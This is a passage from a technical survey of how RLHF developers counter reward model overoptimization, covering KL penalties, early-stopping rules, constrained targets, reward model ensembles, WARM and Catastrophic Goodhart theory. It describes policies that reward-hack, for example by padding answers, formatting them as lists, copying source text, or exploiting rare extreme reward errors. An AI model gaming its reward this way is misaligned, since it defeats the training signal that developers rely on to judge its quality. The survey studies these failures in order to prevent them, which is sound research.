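In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained assistants of up to 52 billion parameters at Anthropic. Their KL penalty did little to constrain the policy, because with a coefficient of 0.001, a divergence of 100 nats lowered the reward by only 0.1 points. They thought the penalty "might actually be wholly unnecessary".

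The team considered human comparison the rigorous way to check a run. Crowdworkers compare answers from snapshots of the policy saved during training, and each snapshot gets an Elo score, a rating calculated from wins and losses as in chess. In one such study the policies improved a lot during training, but their Elo scores didn't match what the reward model had predicted. These comparisons are slow and expensive to collect, so the team also tried a cheaper check.

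They split their existing comparisons into two halves and trained a reward model on each. One model supplied the reward for training, and the other scored the policy's answers without influencing its training. The two scores agreed closely until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used for training gave the policy higher scores than the other model. They repeated this with policies and reward models of seven sizes, from 13 million parameters upwards, and found that larger reward models were harder to exploit.

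They justified the split by analogy with the training and test sets of supervised learning. They also described the failures as an instance of reward hacking, citing work by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, who had built faulty rewards by hand and observed how agents behaved under them. That work is experimental, and the split doesn't depend on it.

Bai and colleagues acknowledged that this check can miss errors the two reward models share. If both overrated length, for example, their scores would rise together while the answers got worse. A gap between the scores is a good reason to suspect the reward, but close agreement is only weak evidence that the policy is still improving.

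They presented the experiment as a study of robustness and didn't turn the 150,000-sample point into a stopping rule. Their remedy was fresh data. Roughly every week, they had crowdworkers compare answers from the latest policies, then trained new reward models and policies on the enlarged dataset. To keep the data varied, they showed crowdworkers several snapshots from different stages of training at once.

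One of the team's failures shows why a single stopping point can be hard to choose. Some early policies answered any remotely sensitive question by recommending therapy or professional help. When the team scored harmlessness and helpfulness separately, these policies' harmlessness scores were at the upper end of the range in the comparison data, while their helpfulness scores were still ordinary. The policies had trained too long on harmlessness and probably not long enough on helpfulness. Stopping earlier would have reduced the first problem but worsened the second, so the team instead trained on a larger share of helpfulness prompts.

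Bai and colleagues also noticed that, for much of training, reward rose in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, the distance measure Gao and colleagues also used. They suggested that while this relation holds, training might only be selecting among the model's existing behaviours, and they hoped such regularities would help reveal unexpected new ones. They did not use this conjecture to decide when to stop training.

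### Stopping on test results

Developers can also score each saved copy of a model on tests of the abilities they care about. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends adversarial prompts, safety tests, calibration checks and human judgments kept out of training. *InfoRM* (2024) instead computes a warning signal from the reward model's internal representation of the answers.

In *EvalStop*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) automated the decision to stop training for companies that run many customers' jobs on shared hardware. Their rule ends a job once its test score has fallen twice in a row, and keeps the best saved copy. In their simulation, 60 percent of the RLHF jobs peaked between 55 and 75 percent of the way through and then declined, while the rest kept improving. The rule stopped 99 percent of the declining jobs, and 98 percent of the jobs it stopped were declining ones. Ending every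 RLHF job at a fixed point stopped all the declining jobs, but they made up only 57 percent of the jobs it ended.

Stopping after two falls in a row is a compromise that depends on how often the developer tests. With a test after every 15 percent of training, stopping at the first fall ended 127 of 200 jobs, many of them because of noise. Waiting for four falls ended only 2, because most declining jobs finished before the fourth fall. The simulation also favours the rule, since its declining jobs rise and fall smoothly apart from the noise. Zhang and colleagues say the main missing test is running the rule on logs from real training.

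The paper cites Prechelt for early stopping and Gao's experiments for the shape of the decline. It also cites Skalse's work on hackability, but only as background on reward hacking. The early stopping rule doesn't depend on Skalse's work, so the influence is at level 5 of the five-level scale.

### A rule from geometry

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when to stop if the developer can see only the proxy reward. Joar Skalse was one of the team, and they used the geometry of his hackability theorem, in which each policy $\pi$ is a point. The point's coordinates, which count how often the policy takes each action $a$ in each state $s$, are called its occupancy measure:

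$$\eta^\pi(s,a) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,P(s_t=s,\;a_t=a).$$

Later steps count for less because the discount $\gamma$ is below 1. The points fill a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces and no dents. Each reward is a direction in that space.

By Skalse's theorem, there is nearly always some small step that raises an imperfect proxy and lowers the true reward. Karwowski and colleagues asked whether training would take such a step. They assumed that training roughly follows steepest ascent, moving in whichever direction raises the proxy fastest. Inside the polytope, that is the proxy's own direction, and the true reward rises too if its direction is less than 90 degrees from the proxy's. Eventually the path hits a face of the polytope and must turn to follow it. Each further turn reduces the proxy gained per unit of distance, and the true reward can start to fall after any turn.

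In two dimensions, let the proxy point north. A run starts in the interior and goes north for 2 units until it hits a wall. It follows that wall for 5 units, gaining 0.6 of proxy reward per unit, and then a flatter wall for another 5, gaining 0.28 per unit. The true reward points 30 degrees away from north, either to the west or to the east. The walls lead the run eastwards, so the two possibilities turn out very differently:

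| Part of the run | Proxy gain | True gain if west of north | True gain if east of north |
|---|---|---|---|
| North through the interior | 2.00 | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| Along the first wall | 3.00 | 0.60 | 4.60 |
| Along the second wall | 1.40 | −1.19 | 3.61 |
| Whole run | 6.40 | 1.14 | 9.94 |

The developer sees only the proxy column, which is the same in both cases. Suppose, though, that the developer knows the true reward is at most $\theta$ degrees from the proxy. A step at an angle $\alpha$ from the proxy's direction could lower some possible true reward when $\alpha + \theta$ exceeds 90 degrees, or equivalently when $\cos\alpha < \sin\theta$. The developer can calculate $\cos\alpha$ from the proxy gained per unit of distance. The rule is therefore to stop at the first policy $\pi_i$ for which

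$$\frac{J_1(\pi_{i+1}) - J_1(\pi_i)}{\lVert \eta^{\pi_{i+1}} - \eta^{\pi_i}\rVert} < \sin\theta\,\lVert R_1\rVert,$$

where $J_1$ is the average proxy reward and $\lVert R_1\rVert$ is the length of the proxy's vector within the polytope's space, which is 1 in the example.

With $\theta = 30$ degrees, $\sin\theta$ is 0.5, so the run may follow the first wall, which gains 0.6 per unit, but must stop before the second, which gains 0.28. Stopping there yields 2.33 instead of 1.14 if the true reward points west, but gives up 3.61 of a possible 9.94 if it points east.

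A bound of 40 degrees would stop the run at the first wall, while a bound of 15 degrees would let it continue to the end. A developer who assumed 15 degrees when the real angle was 30 degrees west would get no protection. If the bound is correct, the rule stops at the last point where no possible true reward has fallen. The team also derived a method that trains for the worst case over all the possible true rewards.

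### What the rule cost in small worlds

Karwowski and colleagues tested this in grids, trees and randomly generated environments with at most a few hundred states. In each, they drew a true reward and a second reward at random, then blended the two in different proportions to make proxies at a range of angles. They trained on each proxy with increasing strength, which gave 30,400 data points. The true reward eventually fell from its peak in 19.3 percent of these, but it never fell under the stopping rule.

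But the rule usually stopped too soon. The average loss of true reward ranged from about 10 percent in the random environments to 44 percent in a grid with a cliff along one edge. The median loss in the random environments was close to 0.1 percent, so a minority of runs accounted for most of the loss there.

Early stopping gained more reward than it lost only when it prevented a large fall. Among the runs with a fall, a line fitted to the results implies that the gain and loss were equal when the fall was about 21 percent of the possible reward, but the line explains less than a quarter of the variation. The team recommended the rule for cases where avoiding a fall matters more than getting a high reward. They also knew the angle between the two rewards because they had built both, whereas a developer doesn't know it.

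### Why a language model can't use it yet

The rule needs a value for the angle $\theta$. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating it from the amount of training data, or directly from expert judgments of the true reward. Estimating it for a language model is very difficult because of how the angle is defined. If each whole answer to a prompt counts as one action, $\cos\theta$ is the correlation between the proxy and the true reward across all possible answers, weighted equally. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{470}$ answers of 100 tokens, and nearly all of them are gibberish.

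Experts could estimate the correlation on ordinary answers, but the rule requires the correlation over all answers, including gibberish. A reward model learns from fairly fluent text and may score gibberish almost at random, so that correlation could be low. If it were 0.1, $\theta$ would be about 84 degrees and $\sin\theta$ about 0.995, and the rule would stop training almost as soon as the path began to turn.

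It also needs the distance between successive occupancy measures. Even in the small grids, the team could not compute the exact path of steepest ascent and used two standard training methods to approximate it. A 14-by-14 grid with five actions already has about $10^{137}$ deterministic policies. The team notes that sampling a policy's behaviour can approximate its occupancy measure, though this may take a lot of computation and give noisy results. With long answers, a sample of several thousand would rarely contain the same answer twice, so counting how often each occurs would give almost no information.

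Readers raised deeper objections to the team's Alignment Forum post, also titled *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. One argued that reinforcement learning on language models is probably very unlike steepest ascent through this polytope, so the results may not carry over. Another argued that Goodhart's law concerns proxies that fail completely in new conditions, such as a British bounty on dead snakes that led people to farm snakes, whereas the rule assumes a bound on how wrong the proxy is. A large $\theta$ can represent such a proxy, but it makes the rule stop so early that the rule is of little use.

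Searches by title, author and topic found no language model training run that uses the rule, but some may exist, since laboratories keep many of their methods private. Later work on the same problem doesn't suggest that the rule was widely adopted. The overoptimization chapter in Lambert's textbook illustrates the problem with Anthropic's split reward models and cites Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, but not Karwowski. Zhang and colleagues don't cite the rule either, although their paper is about early stopping in RLHF.

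### A target for each reward

Another 2023 paper, *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues), took up the problem that Anthropic had met with harmlessness and helpfulness, where different parts of the reward become unreliable at different times. The researchers called stopping on fresh human ratings simple but expensive, and added that when a reward combines several scores, no single stopping point suits all of them. They proposed finding each score's "proxy point", the value beyond which quality falls, and training the policy to reach that value and stay there.

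They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write the next line of an everyday conversation. One reward, METEOR, measured overlap with the line a person had actually written, allowing for synonyms. The other checked whether the new line had the same intent, such as asking a question. They used the average of six other automatic measures of wording and variety in place of human judgment, and chose these measures because the average rose and then fell as training pushed up either reward. The experiment therefore tests a remedy for overoptimization in a setting chosen to produce it, and provides little evidence about human preferences.

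To find the proxy points, they trained separate policies on each reward with no KL penalty and recorded where the average peaked. Because the two rewards are correlated, the best combination differed from the separate peaks. They therefore fitted a surface to the results and took its highest point, which gave targets of 0.48 for intent and 0.23 for METEOR.

The most successful version keeps the policy as close as possible to the reference model while requiring each reward's average $v_i$ to equal its target $c_i$:

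$$\max_\pi\; -D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \quad\text{subject to}\quad v_i = c_i \text{ for each } i.$$

Training gives each reward a weight and adjusts it in proportion to $c_i - v_i$, the reward's target minus its current score. If METEOR is at 0.20, below its target of 0.23, its weight rises. If METEOR reaches 0.25, its weight falls, and if the weight becomes negative, training pushes the score back down. This method can hold one reward steady while another is still improving, whereas early stopping would end the whole run.

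Moskovitz and colleagues' method beat ordinary PPO with fixed weights, even though they gave PPO ten preliminary runs to choose its weights, as many as they had used to find the proxy points. Their method was also more stable when they trained three times as long. Targets 10 percent higher or lower gave worse results, which supports the measured values but also means a developer has to measure them accurately. To avoid many preliminary runs, they tried a version that searches for the targets during a single, longer run. This version did well, but it still requires evaluating the true measure during the run.

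This method is based on constrained optimization. Moskovitz and colleagues cite Eitan Altman's 1999 book on constrained decision problems and a 1963 paper by Hugh Everett on Lagrange multipliers, the adjustable weights that enforce the constraints. They point out that the controller Ziegler and colleagues used to hold the KL divergence near a target already worked like a Lagrange multiplier. The formal guarantees apply to a simplified version of the problem and cover only the average of the policies produced during training, not the final policy.

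The paper cites Goodhart's 1975 article for the adage, and Gao and colleagues for the evidence that quality falls. It doesn't cite Skalse, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, or Manheim and Garrabrant, so formal Goodhart theory doesn't appear even as background. Constrained optimization did shape the method directly, at level 2 or higher.

Unlike Karwowski's rule, the method was later used with a learned reward model. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) re-implements it with a single reward model built from a language model. To find the target, the team trained policies without a KL penalty and plotted how a gold reward model scored them.

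## Where did reward model ensembles come from, and did theory recommend them?

Researchers used a reward model ensemble in RLHF two years before Ziegler and colleagues applied RLHF to language models. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents on people's choices between pairs of short video clips. They fitted three reward predictors and averaged their scores. OpenAI's first language-model teams used a single reward model, and researchers returned to ensembles in 2023 as a remedy for overoptimization.

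### Choosing which comparisons to ask for

The team trained each of the three predictors on its own random sample of the comparisons, drawn with replacement. They rescaled the predictors' scores to a common spread before averaging them. They kept the ensemble because it had helped in early experiments, and they described ensembling as one of the changes they made to cope with neural-network reward models.

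The team also used disagreement among the predictors to save labelers' time. They drew ten times as many candidate pairs of clips as they needed, had each predictor forecast which clip a person would choose, and sent people the pairs with the highest variance in the forecasts. Suppose the three predictors give the left clip a 90, 50 and 10 percent chance of being chosen. The variance is about 0.11, so the pair is a good candidate. If all three give it 50 percent, the variance is zero and the pair stays unlabeled, since the two clips may be equally good. Christiano and colleagues called this method a crude approximation, and in some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random.

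They relied on fresh comparisons to stop agents from exploiting the learned reward. When they collected comparisons only at the start of training, a Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so it played the same rally endlessly.

Everitt and colleagues published their majority-vote theorem the same year, and Victoria Krakovna, who co-wrote that paper, read a draft of Christiano and colleagues' paper. But Christiano and colleagues don't cite the theorem, and they averaged their predictors instead of taking a vote. One predictor with a huge error can shift an average of three by any amount, whereas in a vote the other two could overrule it.

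### Does disagreement reveal error?

By March 2022, researchers had published the idea of using an ensemble against reward exploitation in language models. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, pointed out that a KL penalty may hold a policy back on tasks very different from its pretraining. If developers could tell where the reward model was unreliable, they could instead use risk-averse reinforcement learning, which avoids options with uncertain rewards. Irving had also co-written Ziegler et al., the paper that brought the KL penalty to RLHF.

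Their experiments tested whether disagreement among reward models was informative enough for this. They copied one pretrained model of 417 million parameters several times, gave each copy a new random final layer, and trained the copies on different samples of Stiennon's summary comparisons. They then picked 4,096 of about 93,000 comparisons for the ensemble to learn from. Picking by disagreement worked no better than picking at random.

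In a second experiment, another model generated the labels, so Gleave and Irving knew the exact probability of each one. The rank correlation between the ensemble's disagreement and its error was at most 0.36, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly. Gleave and Irving suspected that the copies were too alike because all of them started from the same pretrained model, and proposed pretraining several smaller models separately.

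More recent measurements are only a little more encouraging. In *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026), a five-member ensemble matched the reference labels on 92.0 percent of comparisons in the tenth where its members disagreed least, and on 59.4 percent in the tenth where they disagreed most. A wrong prediction had higher variance than a right one 67 percent of the time. But the tenth with the most disagreement contained only about 17 percent of the errors, so a developer who discarded it would keep most of them. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares several ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty and finds that the model's size and initialization matter most.

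### Averages, minimums and penalties

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, ran the first study of ensembles as a defence against overoptimization in language models. They compared three ways of combining the scores of $k$ reward models $R_1,\dots,R_k$:

$$R_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i R_i, \qquad R_{\text{worst}} = \min_i R_i, \qquad R_{\text{weighted}} = R_{\text{mean}} - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_i \left(R_i - R_{\text{mean}}\right)^2.$$

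The third rule subtracts a penalty proportional to the variance among the models, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. Suppose three reward models score a clear answer and a padded one:

| Answer | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Worst case | Weighted, $\lambda = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.20 | 1.0 | 1.19 |
| Padded | 2.5 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 1.50 | 0.0 | 0.92 |

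The mean gives the padded answer the higher score because two models overrate it, while the other two rules rank the clear answer first. With $\lambda = 0.1$, though, the padded answer would win again, by 1.38 to 1.20. The ranking changes at a $\lambda$ of about 0.26.

Coste and colleagues overstated the protection when they wrote that the worst-case rule prevents overoptimization as long as at least one model doesn't overestimate the true reward. Under this condition, the lowest score is never above the true reward, so if the lowest score is high, the true reward is too. But the true reward can still fall while the lowest score rises. For example, training could move the policy from an answer with a true reward of 5 and a lowest score of 1 to an answer with a true reward of 3 and a lowest score of 2.

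Their experiments applied Gao and colleagues' gold-reward method to open models. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, the gold model 7 billion, and the proxies between 7 million and 1.3 billion. In some runs the team deliberately mislabeled a quarter of the comparisons, because human labelers disagree at about that rate. Each ensemble had five members trained on the same data, differing only in the starting values of the final layer and the order of the training examples. This was even less variety than Gleave and Irving had used.

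With best-of-$n$ and up to 12,500 draws, all three rules ended with about 30 percent more gold reward than the average single reward model. With the noisy labels, the gain was about 75 percent. The worst-case and weighted rules showed no overoptimization, but the mean rule did when the labels were noisy.

The results for PPO were more mixed. Without a KL penalty, the worst-case and weighted rules reduced the decline in gold reward but didn't stop it. Adding a small penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01, stopped it with almost no loss of performance. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which reduced performance considerably. So the ensemble still needed a KL penalty, but the penalty could be 20 times weaker.

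Coste and colleagues also tracked how much the five models disagreed during PPO. With noisy labels, the variance grew about 2.5 times when the policy trained on the mean, but only about 20 percent with the weighted rule. This suggests that the policy trained on the mean was exploiting errors that only some of the models made. Four or five models seemed to be enough, since the fifth usually added little.

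### What Coste and colleagues drew on

Their method section credits a general finding in machine learning, that combining several estimators makes predictions more robust. The more specific sources fall into three groups:

- For the mean and worst-case rules they cite two optimization textbooks, *Convex Optimization* and *Numerical Optimization*. Preparing for the worst case in a set of possibilities is the central idea of robust optimization, a field that had its own textbook by 2009.
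- For the weighted rule they cite two papers on offline reinforcement learning and one on imitation learning. An offline agent learns from fixed records, as the chatbot of Jaques and colleagues did, and a penalty on uncertain estimates keeps it near what those records cover.
- From formal Goodhart theory they cite Skalse's work on hackability and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's on omitted attributes. Both appear only in an appendix, as background on reward hacking.

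The team knew the formal work well, since David Krueger co-wrote both this paper and Skalse's. But no part of the method depends on that work, so formal Goodhart theory is at level 5 of the five-level scale. Robust optimization and offline reinforcement learning are at level 2 because the team cited them for the rules themselves.

Karwowski and colleagues published their own worst-case method in the same month, October 2023, alongside their early-stopping theorem. The two methods differ in where they take the minimum. Write $J_R(\pi)$ for the average reward of policy $\pi$ under reward $R$. Karwowski's method and Coste's maximize, respectively,

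$$\min_{R}\, J_R(\pi) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\min_i R_i(y)\Big].$$

The first minimum is taken over every reward function within a given angle of the proxy, and the same reward function must score all of the policy's outputs. The second, Coste's rule, is taken over a handful of trained models, and the model with the lowest score can change from answer to answer. Suppose one model scores two answers at 2 and 0, and another scores them at 0 and 2. A policy that gives each answer half the time averages 1 under either model. Coste's rule is more pessimistic because it takes the lower score for each answer, so the policy averages 0.

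The theorem is very unlikely to have prompted the experiments, because both papers were published in the same month and the experiments took hundreds of hours of computing for best-of-$n$ alone. Coste and colleagues don't cite the theorem. The two groups could easily have talked before then, since Skalse had written with Krueger in 2022 and with Karwowski in 2023. But the worst-case rule was already in the textbooks that Coste and colleagues cited, so it needn't have come from such a conversation.

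### Errors that every member shares

Two months later, a team at Google judged ensembles less favourably. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) did roughly what Gleave and Irving had suggested. They pretrained five language models from scratch, varying only the random seed, then trained five reward models from each, which gave 25 for each task and size. They used comparisons labelled by people, whereas Coste's came from a gold model.

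The 25 models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. At the largest size, accuracy on summary comparisons averaged 71.4 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two reward models with different pretraining scored the same 16 candidate answers, their top-scoring answers differed more than half the time. A reward model's top-scoring answer also got higher scores from models with the same pretraining than from models with different pretraining. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore thought that Anthropic's check with split comparisons might understate reward hacking, since both of its reward models had the same pretraining.

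Ensembles worked better when their reward models were pretrained separately. A larger reward model compared best-of-$n$ summaries with those of the starting model. Summaries selected using a separately pretrained ensemble won 90 percent of these comparisons, compared with 87.3 percent for an ensemble built from a single pretrained model and an average of 85.3 percent for individual reward models.

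The minimum did worse overall than the other rules, and the plain mean was usually at or near the top. This may be because the minimum is noisier. Suppose five models have independent, normally distributed errors with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ on every answer. Taking the minimum lowers every score by about $1.16\sigma$ on average, which changes no rankings, and leaves more noise than the mean does ($0.67\sigma$ against $0.45\sigma$). The minimum is worth using only if the models disagree more about bad answers than about good ones. It also means little unless the developer ties the models' scores to a common zero, as Eisenstein and colleagues did with an extra term in training. Otherwise each model's scores for a prompt can include a different arbitrary constant, because comparisons determine only the differences between scores for the same prompt.

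Reinforcement learning still produced reward hacking. The team found five habits that policies developed because every member of the ensemble rewarded them:

- An assistant trained for helpfulness wrote about half its answers as lists, although only about 8 percent of the answers in the comparison data had that format.
- Summaries trained on general quality doubled in length.
- The same summaries copied much longer passages from the original post.
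- Summaries trained for factual consistency became very short.
- They also left out numbers, presumably because a summary with fewer specifics has less to get wrong.

To see why the worst-case rule doesn't help here, write each model's score as the true reward $r^*$, plus a shared error $s$, plus an individual error $e_i$. The minimum is then

$$\min_i R_i(y) = r^*(y) + s(y) + \min_i e_i(y).$$

Taking the lowest score doesn't correct an error that all the models share. Suppose the three models in the earlier example had scored the padded answer at 2.5, 2.3 and 2.4. Its lowest score would be 2.3, well above the clear answer's 1.0. A variance penalty wouldn't help either, because the models agree more closely about the padded answer than about the clear one. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles tend to express uncertainty about borderline cases but too little about inputs far from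 the training data. Reinforcement learning pushes the policy towards such inputs, where all the models can extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

Formal work had recommended combining several measures, but only under conditions that these ensembles don't meet. Under the majority-vote theorem, if three reward models all overrate lists, a developer needs at least four that don't, and more copies of the same pretrained model are unlikely to provide those four. Garrabrant's second proxy also needed errors that were independent of the first proxy's.

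### Tests of the weighted rule

Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, retested Coste's weighted rule against training with a single reward model. The figures are the percentages of answers that a gold model preferred to a human-written one:

| Task and policy | Before training | Single reward model | Weighted ensemble |
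|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 6.1 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 59.6 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 38.1 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 81.8 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 38.3 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 46.9 |

The ensemble did worse than the single reward model on summaries in every case. On instructions it did better, but it only kept the policy near its starting point, while the single reward model made the policy worse than before training. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the ensemble, because each of its three members was smaller than the single reward model to keep the total size similar. Four of the six ensemble results also come from a single run. However, larger reward models didn't improve the poor result for Pythia 1B.

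Ono and colleagues also showed why optimizing for the worst case over a whole set of rewards can be too crude. Many reward models compute a score as $w\cdot h(y)$ plus a constant, where $h(y)$ is the network's internal description of an answer and $w$ is a list of weights. Suppose the true weights lie somewhere within a distance $\epsilon$ of $w$. If the same altered weights must apply to every answer, the worst case subtracts $\epsilon$ times the length of the average $h(y)$ from the policy's average score. This correction pushes the whole policy in one direction, regardless of which answers have reliable scores.

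They therefore considered each answer separately. Training raises an answer's probability if it scores above the average for its prompt and lowers it otherwise. For an answer that is $A$ points from the average, with a description at distance $d$ from the average description, the smallest change in the weights that would reverse this decision is

$$\Delta = \frac{|A|}{d}.$$

The method multiplies the answer's influence on training by $1-\epsilon/\Delta$. With $\epsilon = 0.15$ and $d = 2$, an answer 0.6 points above average has a $\Delta$ of 0.3 and keeps half its influence. An answer only 0.2 points above average has a $\Delta$ of 0.1 and a multiplier of −0.5, so training makes it less likely instead of more likely.

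This method raised the Pythia 1B result on summaries to 60.0 percent and beat all the alternatives in five of the six settings. It needs only one reward model. But with a very weak KL penalty, the gold reward still collapsed, as it had in Coste's PPO runs without a penalty. The team took the reversal distance from research on certifying classifiers against small disturbances, and the worst-case set from robust optimization.

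### One model made from several

Running five reward models takes about five times the memory and computation of running one. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, avoided this cost at Google DeepMind by averaging the models' parameters instead of their scores. If $\phi_i$ is the full list of parameters of reward model $i$, the combined model has

$$\phi_{\text{WARM}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\phi_i.$$

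For a linear model, averaging the parameters would give the same scores as averaging the outputs. In a deep network the two can differ, and averaging the parameters of unrelated networks would normally produce nonsense. It works when all the reward models start from the same pretrained model, because further training then leaves their parameters close enough to average. The team varied the learning rates, data orders and starting checkpoints to make the models different.

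Efficiency was one of three reasons Ramé and colleagues gave for averaging the reward models' parameters instead of their scores. The second was distributional shift, since earlier research had found that models with averaged parameters handle unfamiliar inputs better. The third was noisy labels. Each training run memorizes mislabelled examples differently, and averaging the parameters tends to cancel these differences, whereas averaging the scores preserves the memorized errors. Ramé and colleagues quote the familiar wording of Goodhart's law but base the method on experiments with averaged networks.

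In their summarization tests, a separate preference model favored a policy trained with WARM over one trained with a single reward model in 79.4 percent of comparisons. Averaging more reward models delayed the decline from overoptimization. But WARM's reward models must all start from the same pretrained model. Gleave and Irving blamed this arrangement for their ensemble's failure, and Eisenstein's team improved on it. WARM gains efficiency but gives up separate pretraining, the most effective source of variety.

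Google used WARM to train Gemma 3, a released family of open models. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) says the reinforcement learning stage relied on "improved versions" of WARM and two related techniques. The averaged reward models learned from human feedback, while program execution and known answers supplied rewards for code and mathematics. The stated aims were to improve helpfulness, reasoning and other abilities while minimizing harm. The report's account of this stage doesn't mention Goodhart's law, reward hacking or any formal result. Google's *Introducing Gemma 3*, written for developers, likewise presents distillation, reinforcement learning and model merging as ways to improve performance. If concern about reward hacking influenced Gemma 3, it did so through the WARM paper.

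*Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) later exposed a weakness in WARM. Hadfield-Menell had also co-written the theoretical paper on omitted attributes. The new paper studied a policy whose better answers also carried an unwanted habit, such as using a particular keyword. Labelers preferred the better answers, but their comparisons couldn't show whether they had chosen them for their quality or for the habit. With WARM as the reward, the habit spread to practically every answer, and did so faster than with two other reward models designed to resist hacking. Those two limited the habit somewhat, but the answers also improved much less.

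Averaging parameters keeps what the reward models learned in common and removes what they learned separately. Here, all the models had been trained on the same comparisons and had learned to associate the habit with good answers. Hahm and colleagues deliberately built this association into the policy, and they leave open whether ordinary training would produce it.

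## Did later theory change how the KL penalty is used?

In 2024 two theoretical papers questioned whether KL divergence is the right quantity to penalize. One proved that a KL penalty can fail completely if the proxy reward contains rare but enormous errors. The other derived a different penalty from the correlation between the proxy and the true reward. A year later many developers removed the KL penalty from the training of reasoning models, but mostly for practical reasons.

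### Large rewards at almost no divergence

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) splits the proxy reward $U$ into the true reward $V$ and an error $X$, so that $U = V + X$. Its results depend on the tails of these distributions, meaning how quickly extreme values become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential. A power law in which a score of at least $t$ has probability $t^{-2}$ is heavy-tailed, while a normal distribution is light-tailed.

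If the proxy rewards of the reference model's outputs are heavy-tailed with a finite average, there are policies that have arbitrarily high proxy reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference model. This theorem doesn't assume that the proxy's error is independent of the true reward. It applies to language models because each step only adds a token to the text, and the reward depends only on the finished text.

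The power law shows how this works. Suppose training moves a probability of $t^{-1/2}$ onto the outputs that score at least $t$, and leaves the other outputs in proportion. The average reward rises by about $t^{-1/2} \times t = t^{1/2}$. The divergence is about

$$t^{-1/2}\,\ln\frac{t^{-1/2}}{t^{-2}} = \tfrac{3}{2}\,t^{-1/2}\ln t,$$

which shrinks to zero as $t$ grows.

| Score $t$ | Probability under the reference model | Probability under the new policy | Gain in average reward | KL divergence (nats) |
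|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^4$ | $10^{-8}$ | 1% | 100 | 0.13 |
| $10^6$ | $10^{-12}$ | 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.020 |
| $10^8$ | $10^{-16}$ | 0.01% | 10,000 | 0.003 |

A larger penalty coefficient barely helps. With $\beta = 100$, the policy in the last row gains 10,000 points and loses only about 0.3 to the penalty. It behaves like the reference model 99.99 percent of the time. If the extreme scores come from error and the true reward has no such extremes, the policy's average true reward hardly changes. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

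This cannot happen when the reward is light-tailed. If a score of at least $t$ had probability $e^{-t}$ instead, the shift in the last row would require a KL divergence of about 10,000 nats. In general, with a light-tailed reward, a limited divergence allows only a limited gain, and the gain goes to zero as the divergence does.

A second theorem shows that the KL penalty works well when the true reward $V$ and the error $X$ are light-tailed and independent of each other, and $V$ has no upper limit. Under these conditions, the true reward of the best penalized policy grows without limit as $\beta$ shrinks towards zero. This is because the policy multiplies each output's probability by $e^{U/\beta}$, which equals $e^{V/\beta}$ times $e^{X/\beta}$, and independence means the second factor has no effect on the distribution of $V$.

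For example, let both be normal, with a variance of 1 for the true reward and 4 for the error. At $\beta = 0.5$ the best policy diverges by 10 nats and gains 10 points of proxy reward. Only 2 of those points are real, but the true reward has still risen by two standard deviations. (The theorem needs tails somewhat thinner than exponential ones, which also count as light. With an exponential tail, no best policy exists once $\beta$ is small enough.)

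### Are real reward models heavy-tailed?

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one, Starling, with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and also used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by a Llama chat model. In most cases, the scores looked roughly normally distributed. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, but the team gave more weight to its scores for the Llama text, which is closer to what a real reference model would write.

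Random sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so they also searched for high-scoring sequences with a method designed for attacking language models. The best one was so improbable under Llama that a policy producing it 1 percent of the time would diverge from Llama by 13.35 nats, and the policy would gain only about 0.026 points of reward. Selecting ordinary high-scoring answers would gain far more for the same divergence. The search covered a tiny fraction of the more than $10^{2000}$ possible sequences, so it can't rule out a heavy tail.

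They think the failure is possible but not the most likely result of ordinary training with a fixed penalty, where the reward and the divergence would probably both keep growing. The theorem shows that harmful policies exist, but not that a training run will find one. A run that sampled a hundred million outputs would have about a one in a hundred million chance of seeing an output from the last row of the table.

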